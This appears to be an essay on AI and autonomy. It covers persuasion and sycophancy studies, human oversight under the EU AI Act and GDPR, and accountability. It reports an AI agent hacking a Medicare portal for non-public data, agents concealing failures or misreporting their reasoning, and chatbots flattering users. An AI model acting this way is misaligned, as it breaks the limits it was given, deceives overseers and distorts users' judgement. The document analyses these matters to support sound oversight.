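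On the relational view, autonomy requires more than a well-behaved chatbot. Even honest advice won't help the tenant much if she can't afford any flat in the city. In *Designing Artificial Intelligence for Autonomy*, Alfrink (2025) argues that AI principles usually focus on individuals and neglect the institutions and social norms around them, and that they tend to assume autonomy means the same thing everywhere. He wants designers to negotiate its meaning with the people a system affects.

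### One conversation, four kinds of influence

Suppose the office has refused the tenant's claim because her form was late, and she asks the chatbot on its website whether to appeal.

In one version, the chatbot explains that the tribunal accepts a hospital stay as a reason for lateness, lists the documents she would need, warns that an appeal takes two months and recommends that she go ahead. This is persuasion, because the chatbot tries to change her mind with reasons that she can check and reject.

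In another case, the office wants fewer appeals. Her earlier messages show that she is afraid of her landlord, so the chatbot mentions, as if in passing, that legal disputes can strain relations at home. Laitinen and Sahlgren adopt a definition of manipulation as hidden influence that exploits weaknesses in a person's decision-making. By that definition, the chatbot is manipulating her even if everything it says is true.

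The chatbot might instead show a large button marked "Accept the decision" above a small one marked "Appeal". This is a nudge, because the tenant can still choose either without penalty. To pass Laitinen and Sahlgren's test, the designer must be able to state the nudge's purpose openly and the tenant must be able to accept it. An office that made "Accept the decision" larger to save money would fail, but one that put "Appeal" on top because most such appeals succeed might pass.

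Finally, the chatbot might file the appeal without asking her because it concludes that she would win. Laitinen and Sahlgren think such paternalism can be justified if it is very likely to prevent a substantial harm, its benefits outweigh its risks, and no less intrusive method would work. Filing without asking might well meet the first two conditions, but it fails the third because the chatbot could have asked her.

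The first two versions could look almost identical in a transcript. They differ in the office's purpose and what the tenant knows about it, which makes manipulation difficult to study and to regulate.

### How far chatbots change political views

The largest experiments on AI persuasion measure changes of opinion but do not assess whether the influence was legitimate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The treatment conversations lasted nine minutes on average. The most persuasive off-the-shelf model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinion by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale compared with a control group. A month after the first experiment, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

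Telling AI models to use facts and evidence raised their persuasive effect from 8.3 points to 10.6. Giving them personal information, which many people fear will help AI find each person's weak points, added less than half a point on average. Offering evidence is how persuasion is supposed to work, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. If a person changes her mind because of a false statistic, her new belief rests on deception even though she reasoned from evidence.

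Those participants had agreed to talk about politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, studied people who were using a chatbot for their own purposes. They built an assistant, let registered voters in three American states use it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

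Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers vary), while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. In a vote on the policy, the open conversation would have shifted 21% of votes in the intended direction. The estimate for stealth persuasion was 1%, too small to distinguish from zero. Four in ten people in the stealth group never encountered the argument, and the group as a whole rated the assistant as more biased and was less willing to keep using it.

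The experiment may understate how well covert influence works, because participants knew they were in a study and a determined company could train a model specifically to persuade. It may also overstate it, because the researchers paid people to use the assistant often and chose a subject on which few Americans have firm views. In a side experiment, they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to present it favourably. The effect was 0.168 standard deviations, and most of it remained three weeks later. Covert influence therefore seems to work better on people who have come to discuss the subject on which someone wants to influence them, such as the tenant asking the office's own chatbot about her appeal.

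### Flattery and advice

A chatbot can also distort someone's judgement by agreeing with them. Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery "sycophancy". Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, gave 11 models posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic chatbot or a non-sycophantic one. On seven-point scales, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were about one point more convinced that they had been right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship than those who used the other. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more.

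*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people. Compared with users of a neutral chatbot, users of a sycophantic one became nearly as inclined to seek personal advice from it as from friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with real social contact at 5.51 out of 7, against 5.70 in the neutral group, though they spent no less time with other people. The effects are small, but they matter for the relational view because friends and family are the people most likely to tell someone they are wrong.

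Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) reached a more favourable result in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 decision problems, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they leaned and then decided, some after talking to a chatbot and some without. The chatbot offered 63% more arguments for a person's leaning than against it. Even so, among people who leaned in opposite directions, those who talked to the chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who did not. The researchers also surveyed 249 experts, 82% of whom had predicted the opposite. An even more flattering chatbot weakened this effect but did not push people further apart than having no chatbot.

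These findings are compatible because Cheng and colleagues compared a flattering chatbot with a more candid one, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared advice from a flattering chatbot with no advice. An investor may do better with a chatbot's biased but informative arguments than with none. Someone who has quarrelled with his sister already has strong feelings about it and may need more candour than a flattering chatbot provides.

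Users' preferences won't reliably fix the problem. In a separate study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried unlabelled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one, mostly because they felt it understood them best and found it easy to talk to. There is probably a limit to how much flattery people want, since Conlon and Schwardmann found that people liked an extra-flattering version of a chatbot less than the ordinary one, but the ordinary one was already sycophantic.

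### Losing the skill

People can lose competence even when every answer they get is correct. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran an experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those without one, but 17% worse on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the loss.

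Experienced professionals may also lose skills when they use AI. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres began using AI for other patients. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. The study was not randomised, so differences between the patients could explain part of the fall.

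People can lose a skill without losing autonomy. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, give the example of sailors who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite positioning. The paper counts the loss of a skill as disempowering only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, judge by their own values or act on them. By that standard, forgetting how to format a spreadsheet is harmless. The Turkish students' loss is more serious, because someone who can't do the mathematics also can't tell when the chatbot gets it wrong.

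### Measuring autonomy in use

Sharma and colleagues, a team from Anthropic and two other institutions, used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for the potential to disempower users by distorting their beliefs, replacing their value judgements, or taking over actions that ought to express their values. At the severe level, the potential to distort beliefs was the most common, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 of them. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

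Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.018% of conversations, there was evidence that users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a romantic partner a message that the chatbot had written. Some regretted it at once, and one typical comment was "it wasn't me". In another 0.048%, users had adopted false beliefs, and most went on believing them.

The researchers also examined conversations that users had chosen to rate. Conversations with the potential to disempower users received more approval than average, and so did those in which users had actually adopted false beliefs. Approval was well below average only where users' actions or value judgements had been distorted, and those users often expressed regret. These ratings show the weakness in Christman's test in practice. If a company asks users straight after a conversation whether they endorse it, the answers won't identify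 those who don't know that they have been misled. A company that trains its models on such ratings may even reward them for misleading users.

The study does not cover what users did after a conversation ended, their other conversations, or other companies' products. It also does not directly measure a person's values. Its figures for actual harm are therefore probably too low, and its figures for potential harm include many people who were not harmed.

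Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, took a different approach and tested the models themselves. They wrote 3,000 simulated requests, 500 for each of six behaviours, and used an AI judge to score 25 models:

| Behaviour | What a high score requires | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | Asking for crucial missing information | 24% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Following the user's unusual values | 42% |
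| Correct misinformation | Pointing out an error the user has not asked about | 40% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaving a major life choice to the user | 39% |
| Encourage learning | Guiding a student without giving the answer | 34% |
| Maintain social boundaries | Declining to act as, say, a romantic partner | 33% |

Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on value manipulation. On social boundaries, its Claude 3.5 models scored around 90%, while the newer Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%, so support for autonomy does not automatically improve as models become more capable. The scores are better evidence for this than for how current products behave, because companies have since replaced all these models.

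The benchmark measures a model's reply to one message, not what happens to a person over weeks of use. Its scores also depend on contestable views about autonomy. In the value manipulation tests, for example, a user might want to choose between options based on palindromes, and a model loses points for steering them towards the option that pays more. Laitinen and Sahlgren would call that persuasion if the model gives its reasons openly. Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people score some of the same responses, and these raters agreed with one another less than the AI judge agreed with their average. The researchers advise developers not to treat the scores as a target.

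### What Article 5 bans

Article 5 of the AI Act turns part of this into law. It bans selling or using an AI system that works through subliminal techniques, which people cannot consciously perceive, or through "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones. The ban applies only if the techniques have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A second ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation, again where significant harm results or is likely.

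The chatbot that plays on the tenant's fear of her landlord might fall under either ban. Losing 900 euros a month could lead to eviction, which is surely a significant harm. It is harder to show that she would otherwise have appealed. Suppose the office shows 1,000 refused tenants the manipulative wording and another 1,000 a neutral one, and 200 in the first group and 300 in the second appeal. A regulator could infer that the manipulative wording deterred about 100 tenants from appealing, but could not identify them. This would be a bigger problem for a tenant seeking compensation than for a regulator, who can rely on likely harm to a group.

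Intent is a separate difficulty. The Commission's original proposal covered only techniques used "in order to" distort behaviour. The final text also covers techniques that merely have that effect, and under the Act's recitals nobody need have intended the harm. But the word "purposefully" remains, and a chatbot may flatter its users only because its developer trained it on their approval. The developer could argue that it never chose a manipulative technique. Regulators might answer that it did choose if it knew what its training produced and kept the result. Until courts settle this, a case built on internal documents will be safer than one built on a chatbot's behaviour alone.

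The behaviour itself may be easier to prove. Velez and colleagues note that covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so independent auditors could regularly send it the same questions and look for changes in its answers. But most of the effects in the experiments would probably fall below the legal threshold. A small drop in satisfaction with one's friends is hard to call significant harm, even if it affects millions of people. According to the recitals, harm can accumulate over time, but someone would still have to trace it to one product.

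### Delegation as a free choice

People can hand a decision to AI as freely as they can make it themselves, so relying on AI need not reduce their autonomy. Laitinen and Sahlgren accept this when the choice is deliberate and uncoerced and leaves the person more time for things that matter to them. Sharma and colleagues also distinguish deferring to AI from being disempowered by it. HumanAgencyBench is open to criticism here because it marks a model down for making an important decision even when the user has explained why they want it to. If an exhausted woman asks a chatbot to choose between two jobs and it refuses for her own good, its refusal is paternalistic.

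The objection applies only to a person's own affairs, not to the office's decision to use an agent on its tenants. Even if a person makes a free and informed choice to enter an arrangement, it may no longer be voluntary months later.

Suppose the tenant now has her own AI agent to deal with her bills, her landlord and the benefits office. She can cancel it with one click. But a year later, the agent has all the correspondence, she no longer knows which deadlines are coming, and the advice service that used to help her has closed for lack of clients. She still has the right to take back control, but she could lose the flat if she does.

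A choice to delegate stays revocable in practice only if the person can notice when things go wrong, still has the skill or help to take over, and can get the records out. The first condition is easy to overlook. The philosopher Stefan Buijsman and his co-authors argue that AI support can erode autonomy in a field of expertise where people have no reliable sign that the system has failed, and where their own values may shift without their noticing. The tenant could protect herself by handling her own affairs for one month each year, as long as she was willing to give up some of the time the agent saves. (Whether an official can override a system that decides about other people is a further problem.)

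Some acts cannot be undone by ending the delegation. The users who sent a chatbot's words to a partner could not unsend the message, even if they stopped using the chatbot the same evening. For irreversible decisions, a request for approval before the agent acts protects a person better than a right to cancel afterwards.

An autonomous person doesn't always want to be able to revoke an instruction. A gambler may ask an AI agent to block his betting accounts for a year and to ignore him if he changes his mind. He is limiting his future choices for the sake of a value he holds more deeply than the urge to bet. Lifting the block at his first request would serve the urge, so keeping it probably respects his autonomy best. The case for keeping it depends on his having set the terms himself, for a fixed time, while he was thinking clearly.

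## Can people oversee what AI systems decide?

When people use AI to make decisions about others, the usual safeguard is an official who can overrule the system. The official typically has far less time for each case than the person affected would want, and sees the case only after the system has reached an answer.

### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The three arrangements in the EU's 2019 guidelines catch different mistakes. Suppose a software update makes the benefits agent overlook letters from one hospital. An official in the loop, who approves each refusal, could notice the overlooked letter in the file. A supervisor on the loop might see refusals rise from 20% to 23% in a week, but wouldn't know which ones are wrong. The head of the office, who is in command, can suspend the agent, but she needs one of the others to tell her about the problem.

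If from its first day the agent has wrongly refused people who care for a sick relative, there will be no jump in the refusal rate to alert the supervisor. An official who sees one such refusal may take it for an isolated case. Someone has to review a sample of old cases to find the pattern.

Keeping a person in the loop becomes harder when an agent takes many steps. If the benefits agent asked for approval at eight points in each of 10,000 claims a year, officials would face 80,000 requests. So far, companies have mostly limited how much their agents do without human involvement. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Human evaluation was the main check on quality in 74% of the systems.

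### What Article 14 demands

The AI Act's rules on human oversight apply to high-risk systems. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider (the company that develops a system or puts it on the market) must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. The provider can build safeguards into the system or specify measures for the deployer, which is the organisation that uses it. The system must also enable its overseers, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

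- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it safely

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to check each decision, so the benefits office could probably comply with a supervisor on the loop. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, where two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this rule for police, border and asylum authorities.

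A separate article sets out the deployer's duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and give them the necessary support. It must also tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. Neither article mentions time for oversight, although a court might treat it as part of "support".

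Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, find that the Act expressly requires providers to make overseers aware of automation bias, even though deployers control many of its causes, such as workload and tiredness. They argue that deployers should share this duty. A provider may also try to meet the duty just by printing a warning, which Laux and Ruschemeier argue would not be enough because the Act requires oversight to be effective.

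Enforcement would still be difficult. A single bad decision can't prove automation bias, because attentive officials also make mistakes. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on psychologists, who could look for signs of inattention in the records, such as approvals seconds apart. Some decisions also have no agreed right answer to compare with the official's answer.

An office cannot avoid these duties by adding a human reviewer. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the Commission's draft guidance, under which human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk". But the Act exempts some systems that pose no significant risk, including certain tools that check a finished human assessment. The provider decides whether its own product qualifies. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias could give a checking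 tool more influence than its provider intended.

The postponement that the Commission proposed in November 2025 is now law. The *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026), from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, identifies the amending law as Regulation 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026. The duties for uses such as benefits decisions will therefore apply from 2 December 2027. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), systems that public authorities were using before the Act's cut-off date need not comply until 2 August 2030, unless their design changes significantly.

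### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's older privacy law, already gives people some protection from decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It allows such decisions only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them with suitable safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents.

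The word "solely" in Article 22 seems to let an organisation avoid the rule easily by having an employee approve whatever the computer recommends. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on a version of this problem on 7 December 2023. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) notes that this was the Court's first chance to interpret Article 22.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) began when a lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. It told the woman her score but, citing trade secrecy, refused to say which factors it had used and how it had weighted them. It also argued that it made no decisions, since its clients chose whether to lend.

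The Court held that the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score to the woman, and the bank could not have explained it. The Court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. It left the German court to decide whether national law provided a valid exception.

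The judgment matters to the tenant because the agent's recommendation may count as the decision if officials almost always follow it, even when a human signs. The comparison isn't exact because the office both runs the agent and makes the final decision, so the gap that worried the Court is smaller here. But Laux and Ruschemeier conclude from the ruling that a deployer can meet all the AI Act's oversight duties and still be making automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR.

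The office could then continue only under one of the exceptions, most likely a law authorising automated benefits decisions. The Court held that such a law must at least let people obtain human intervention, give their point of view and challenge the result. The tenant would therefore have a right to human intervention, which Article 14 does not give her.

That protection may change because the Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 in its "Digital Omnibus", a package of changes to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the new version would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. According to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), an early compromise text from the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (22 October 2026)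 reports that the Council has since agreed its position and will negotiate with the European Parliament.

### Meaningful human control

Philosophers have tried to define what separates real control from merely signing off on a decision. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where critics feared that a machine might kill someone without any person being responsible. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions for such control, which *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) later developed for engineers.

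The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare this to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with the temperature but not with the humidity. The benefits office could test its agent by submitting the same late claim with and without a hospital stay. If a hospital stay is a good excuse, the result should change, but changing only the tenant's surname should make no difference.

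The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to have a proper technical and moral understanding of it, so that others can trace its behaviour and effects back to that person. The benefits office would fail this condition if its officials knew benefits law but not how the agent read documents, and the supplier's engineers understood the software but didn't know that a refusal could lead to eviction.

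Under these conditions, approving every decision is neither necessary nor sufficient for meaningful control. For example, an official who clicks "approve" 200 times a day adds no meaningful control if they don't know that the agent ignores hospital stays.

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derive four properties that engineers can work towards:

| Property | In the benefits office |
|---|---|
| The system has an explicit domain, set by moral as well as technical limits, and stays within it | The agent may decide routine claims but must pass on any case that could make a family homeless |
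| People and AI have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits | Officials know that the agent reads handwriting badly, and the agent applies the office's meaning of "good reason" |
| People have the ability and authority to control the system that their responsibility requires | The official who answers for a refusal can reverse it and has time to read the file |
| Explicit links connect the system's actions to the people responsible | A log shows who set the rule on late forms, who approved it and when |

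The theory doesn't specify whose reasons should count. A tenant wants the agent to respond to her illness, while a taxpayer may want it to respond to the risk of fraud. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues recommend that designers involve those affected when they set the limits, but an agent can't track both sets of reasons when they conflict. The tracing condition also requires little. An engineer in another country might understand the system perfectly but have no power over how the office uses it, which is why the property about authority matters so much.

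### When review adds errors

A reviewer with full authority can still make decisions worse. Suppose the agent now handles a harder mix of claims and gets 500 of 10,000 decisions wrong. Officials review all 10,000 and correct 40% of the errors, leaving 300. But they also overturn 3% of the 9,500 correct decisions, which adds 285 new errors and brings the total to 585.

The general rule follows from the same steps. Let e be the system's error rate, c the share of errors that reviewers catch, and f the share of correct decisions that they wrongly overturn. The error rate after review is the errors they miss plus the errors they add:

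e(1 − c) + f(1 − e)

Review improves accuracy only if this is less than e, which simplifies to:

c·e > f(1 − e)

In the example, c·e is 0.02 and f(1 − e) is 0.0285, so review fails the test. Dividing both sides of the rule by f·e gives c/f > (1 − e)/e. At an error rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 19, so reviewers must be more than 19 times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one. These officials are only about 13 times as likely. They would break even if they caught 57% of the errors, or if they wrongly overturned about 2.1% of the correct decisions.

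The same officials would reduce errors if the agent were less accurate. If it got 2,000 decisions wrong, they would correct 800 of those and change 240 correct decisions to wrong ones, so errors would fall to 1,440. If it got only 100 wrong, they would correct 40 and change 297 correct decisions to wrong ones, so errors would rise to 357. As AI improves, reviewers have to become more accurate or intervene less often.

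One solution is to review only the decisions where errors are most common. Suppose the agent grants 8,000 claims and refuses 2,000, and that 200 of the grants and 300 of the refusals are wrong. If the officials' catch rate and false-overturn rate are the same for both kinds of decision, the results are:

| | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful grants | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 300 | 200 | 500 |
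| Officials review every decision | 414 | 171 | 585 |
| Officials review only refusals | 180 | 251 | 431 |

Reviewing every decision harms tenants most, because officials turn 234 correct grants into refusals. Reviewing only refusals protects tenants and reduces total errors, though the office makes 51 more wrongful payments. It also gives officials more time for each case. With 1,000 hours a year, they can spend 6 minutes on each of 10,000 decisions or 30 minutes on each of 2,000 refusals, and the extra time should help them catch more errors.

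The office can't learn any of this from how often officials disagree with the agent. Perfect reviewers would overturn 500 of the 10,000 decisions and remove every error. The officials in the example overturn almost as many, 485, but increase the number of errors by 85. To estimate c and f, the office would have to know the right answers, for example by having an independent panel decide a random sample of claims from scratch.

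### What the studies found

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), written before AI agents were in wide use, the policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that prescribed human oversight. He concluded that people mostly could not do what the policies expected, and that the promise of oversight made faulty systems look legitimate. He argued that, before using an algorithm, agencies should show evidence that the proposed oversight would work.

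In 2024 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people and AI together did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone. The result depended on whether the people or the AI were better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. People who are better at a task than the AI can probably also tell when to ignore its answer.

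Most of those experiments tested systems much weaker than today's, so their average is a poor guide to current accuracy. The pattern still matters, because as AI improves, more tasks come to resemble the hotel reviews.

Training people to use AI doesn't remove automation bias. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors who had taken a course in AI to diagnose written cases with advice from a chatbot, which they were free to ignore. Doctors who received advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases scored 73%, compared with 85% for those who received unaltered advice.

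Overseeing an agent is harder than checking one piece of advice, because the agent presents finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that visibly failed, and sometimes code that passed the available checks but had a hidden defect. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran general checks that could not have revealed the fault. Some found evidence of the defect but misread it.

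The same researchers had earlier interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who described how such habits form. One person checked an AI system's work carefully until it had done well several times, then stopped. Another became careful again only after the AI cited an article that didn't exist. This is a problem for the benefits office, where a wrongful refusal looks much like a correct one and no error message appears.

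Better displays may help people oversee AI agents less than designers hope. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. People given a detailed record of the agent's steps missed small errors that had large effects. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but did not make them meaningfully more accurate. An office that measured only speed and satisfaction would have overestimated how much the new display improved oversight.

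Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing AI gradually makes people less able to oversee it. People who approve one request after another stop paying attention, which researchers call "approval fatigue". They also lose the skills they would need to take over, as the Polish doctors may have done after using AI in colonoscopies. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this "irony of automation" in 1983, observing that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that companies often train models on human feedback, so careless approvals could teach future models that their errors were acceptable.

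They wrote a position paper, and the evidence for long-term decline in the people who oversee agents is still thin. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticises the wider field for relying on artificial checking tasks or on theory. Laboratory studies could err in either direction. Participants have less at stake than an official responsible for a decision, but they probably meet more errors than the user of a good agent, which should keep them more alert.

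The amount of human review needed depends partly on the AI system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same target of 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%. Over 10,000 tasks, that is a difference of 960 reviews, which a buyer who compared only accuracy would have missed.

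### Does oversight only shift the blame?

Green feared that oversight policies would shift responsibility from agency leaders and suppliers to front-line staff. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that developers of AI agents tell users to check the output but give them few ways to do so.

The complaint is fair where an organisation gives reviewers responsibility without power. Suppose the head of the benefits office allows six minutes per file, sets a quota, and questions anyone who often disagrees with the agent. An official then wrongly approves a refusal that leads to an eviction. She formally made the final decision, but her manager's choices made the mistake likely. Blaming her would also leave those choices in place for the next official.

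This is an argument against bad oversight, and it does not show that all oversight is bad. The bird experiment and the review of refusals both show people improving on a machine's results. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues offer a better principle, which is that nobody's responsibility should exceed their authority, and nobody's authority should exceed their ability. By that standard, the official answers for ignoring a hospital letter that she had time to read. The head of the office answers for the six minutes, and the supplier for an interface that hid the letter. (Liability law determines who must compensate the tenant.)

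The AI Act partly follows this principle, because it requires deployers to choose competent overseers and give them authority and support. But an office could satisfy an inspector with job descriptions and training certificates. Green's demand for evidence in advance is stricter, and the test c·e > f(1 − e) is one form this evidence could take.

### What reviewers need

Reviewers need enough time to form their own view of a case. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating staff to keep them attentive and adding pauses at important points. An office with too few staff to read every file properly should review fewer files, since skimming them all may add more errors than it removes. An agent that takes many steps could pause for approval only before irreversible ones.

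An official who can override an AI agent's refusal only by filling in a four-page form, or who must meet a target for agreeing with the agent, has less authority than the rules suggest. Someone must also have the power to suspend the system when it keeps making the same error. Individual officials usually lack that power, so the office needs a way for them to report repeated errors to someone who has it.

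Reviewers also need information from sources other than the system they are checking. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that agents sometimes give misleading accounts of their own reasoning or conceal failures, so a fluent summary from the agent can't replace the tenant's form and letters. People who see a machine's answer first tend to agree with it, so officials could decide a sample of claims before seeing the agent's answer.

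The bird experiment suggests that training in the subject itself matters most. Warnings about automation bias, which Article 14 mentions, cost less, but the doctors in Pakistan had studied AI and still followed bad advice. Officials who never decide claims unaided will slowly lose the ability to recognise a wrong decision. The office could have each official handle some claims without the agent every month. It could also slip known errors into their normal work so that they learn which kinds they miss.

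Meeting these conditions costs money, which reduces the savings that led the office to buy the agent. Even a well-run review may fail the test if the agent is much better than its reviewers. The office might then keep human review for tenants who ask for it and spend the rest of the money on correcting the agent's most common errors. If the errors are too serious to leave uncorrected and officials can't reliably find them, the office should not let the agent decide those claims.

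## Who answers when an AI system does harm?

Suppose the benefits office lets the agent decide those claims anyway. The agent overlooks a hospital letter and refuses a tenant's claim, and she loses her flat. She will want an explanation and her rent money, and perhaps to see someone penalised. Whether she gets any of these depends on who is accountable to her for the decision.

### The parts of accountability

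In 2007 Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, described accountability as a relationship between an actor, which answers for its conduct, and a forum, such as a court, parliament or auditor, which judges it. Cranefield and Oren (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, cite a review that found 113 definitions of accountability in research on non-governmental organisations alone, but they conclude that definitions from several disciplines have much the same core.

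Bovens's definition covers who answers, to whom, for what conduct, by what standard and with what consequence. For a refused claim, the named official answers to the tribunal, which applies benefits law and may order payment. The supplier answers to the office for whether the software meets the terms of their contract. The tenant isn't a party to that contract, so if the fault lies in the software, she depends on the office to pursue the supplier.

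Accountability normally has three phases: the actor gives an account, the forum questions it, and the forum reaches a judgement. An office that sends the tenant a clear letter about its decision to refuse her has completed only the first phase. If nobody can challenge the letter, the office has been transparent but not accountable.

The consequence need not be a punishment. Cranefield and Oren describe four remedies from research on public services. For the tenant, redress would mean getting the rent support she was due, and compensation might cover the cost of moving. A sanction could mean fining the office or dismissing a manager. A guarantee of non-repetition would require the office to correct how its agent reads hospital letters.

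### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that provides statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it hacked the Medicare portal and retrieved public and non-public data. It was an internal agent that ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

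OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. On 10 September, 29 days later, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tip-offs from the public. Staff noticed the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email and three months after the break-in.

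OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records or personal information. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

OpenAI was clearly the one that should answer, and on 28 September it apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026) reports that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, and that the company conceded it had botched the matter. A corporate apology does not establish who inside the company chose to run the agent without safeguards, or why four weeks passed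 before anyone wrote to the Australian government.

The forum was a bigger problem, because nobody can question conduct they don't know about. No one in the Australian government knew about the incident for 83 days, and OpenAI may not have known for up to 54 of them. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, later found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also criticised the government's own procedures, which officials had designed for malicious attacks and which did not help them recognise a new kind of incident.

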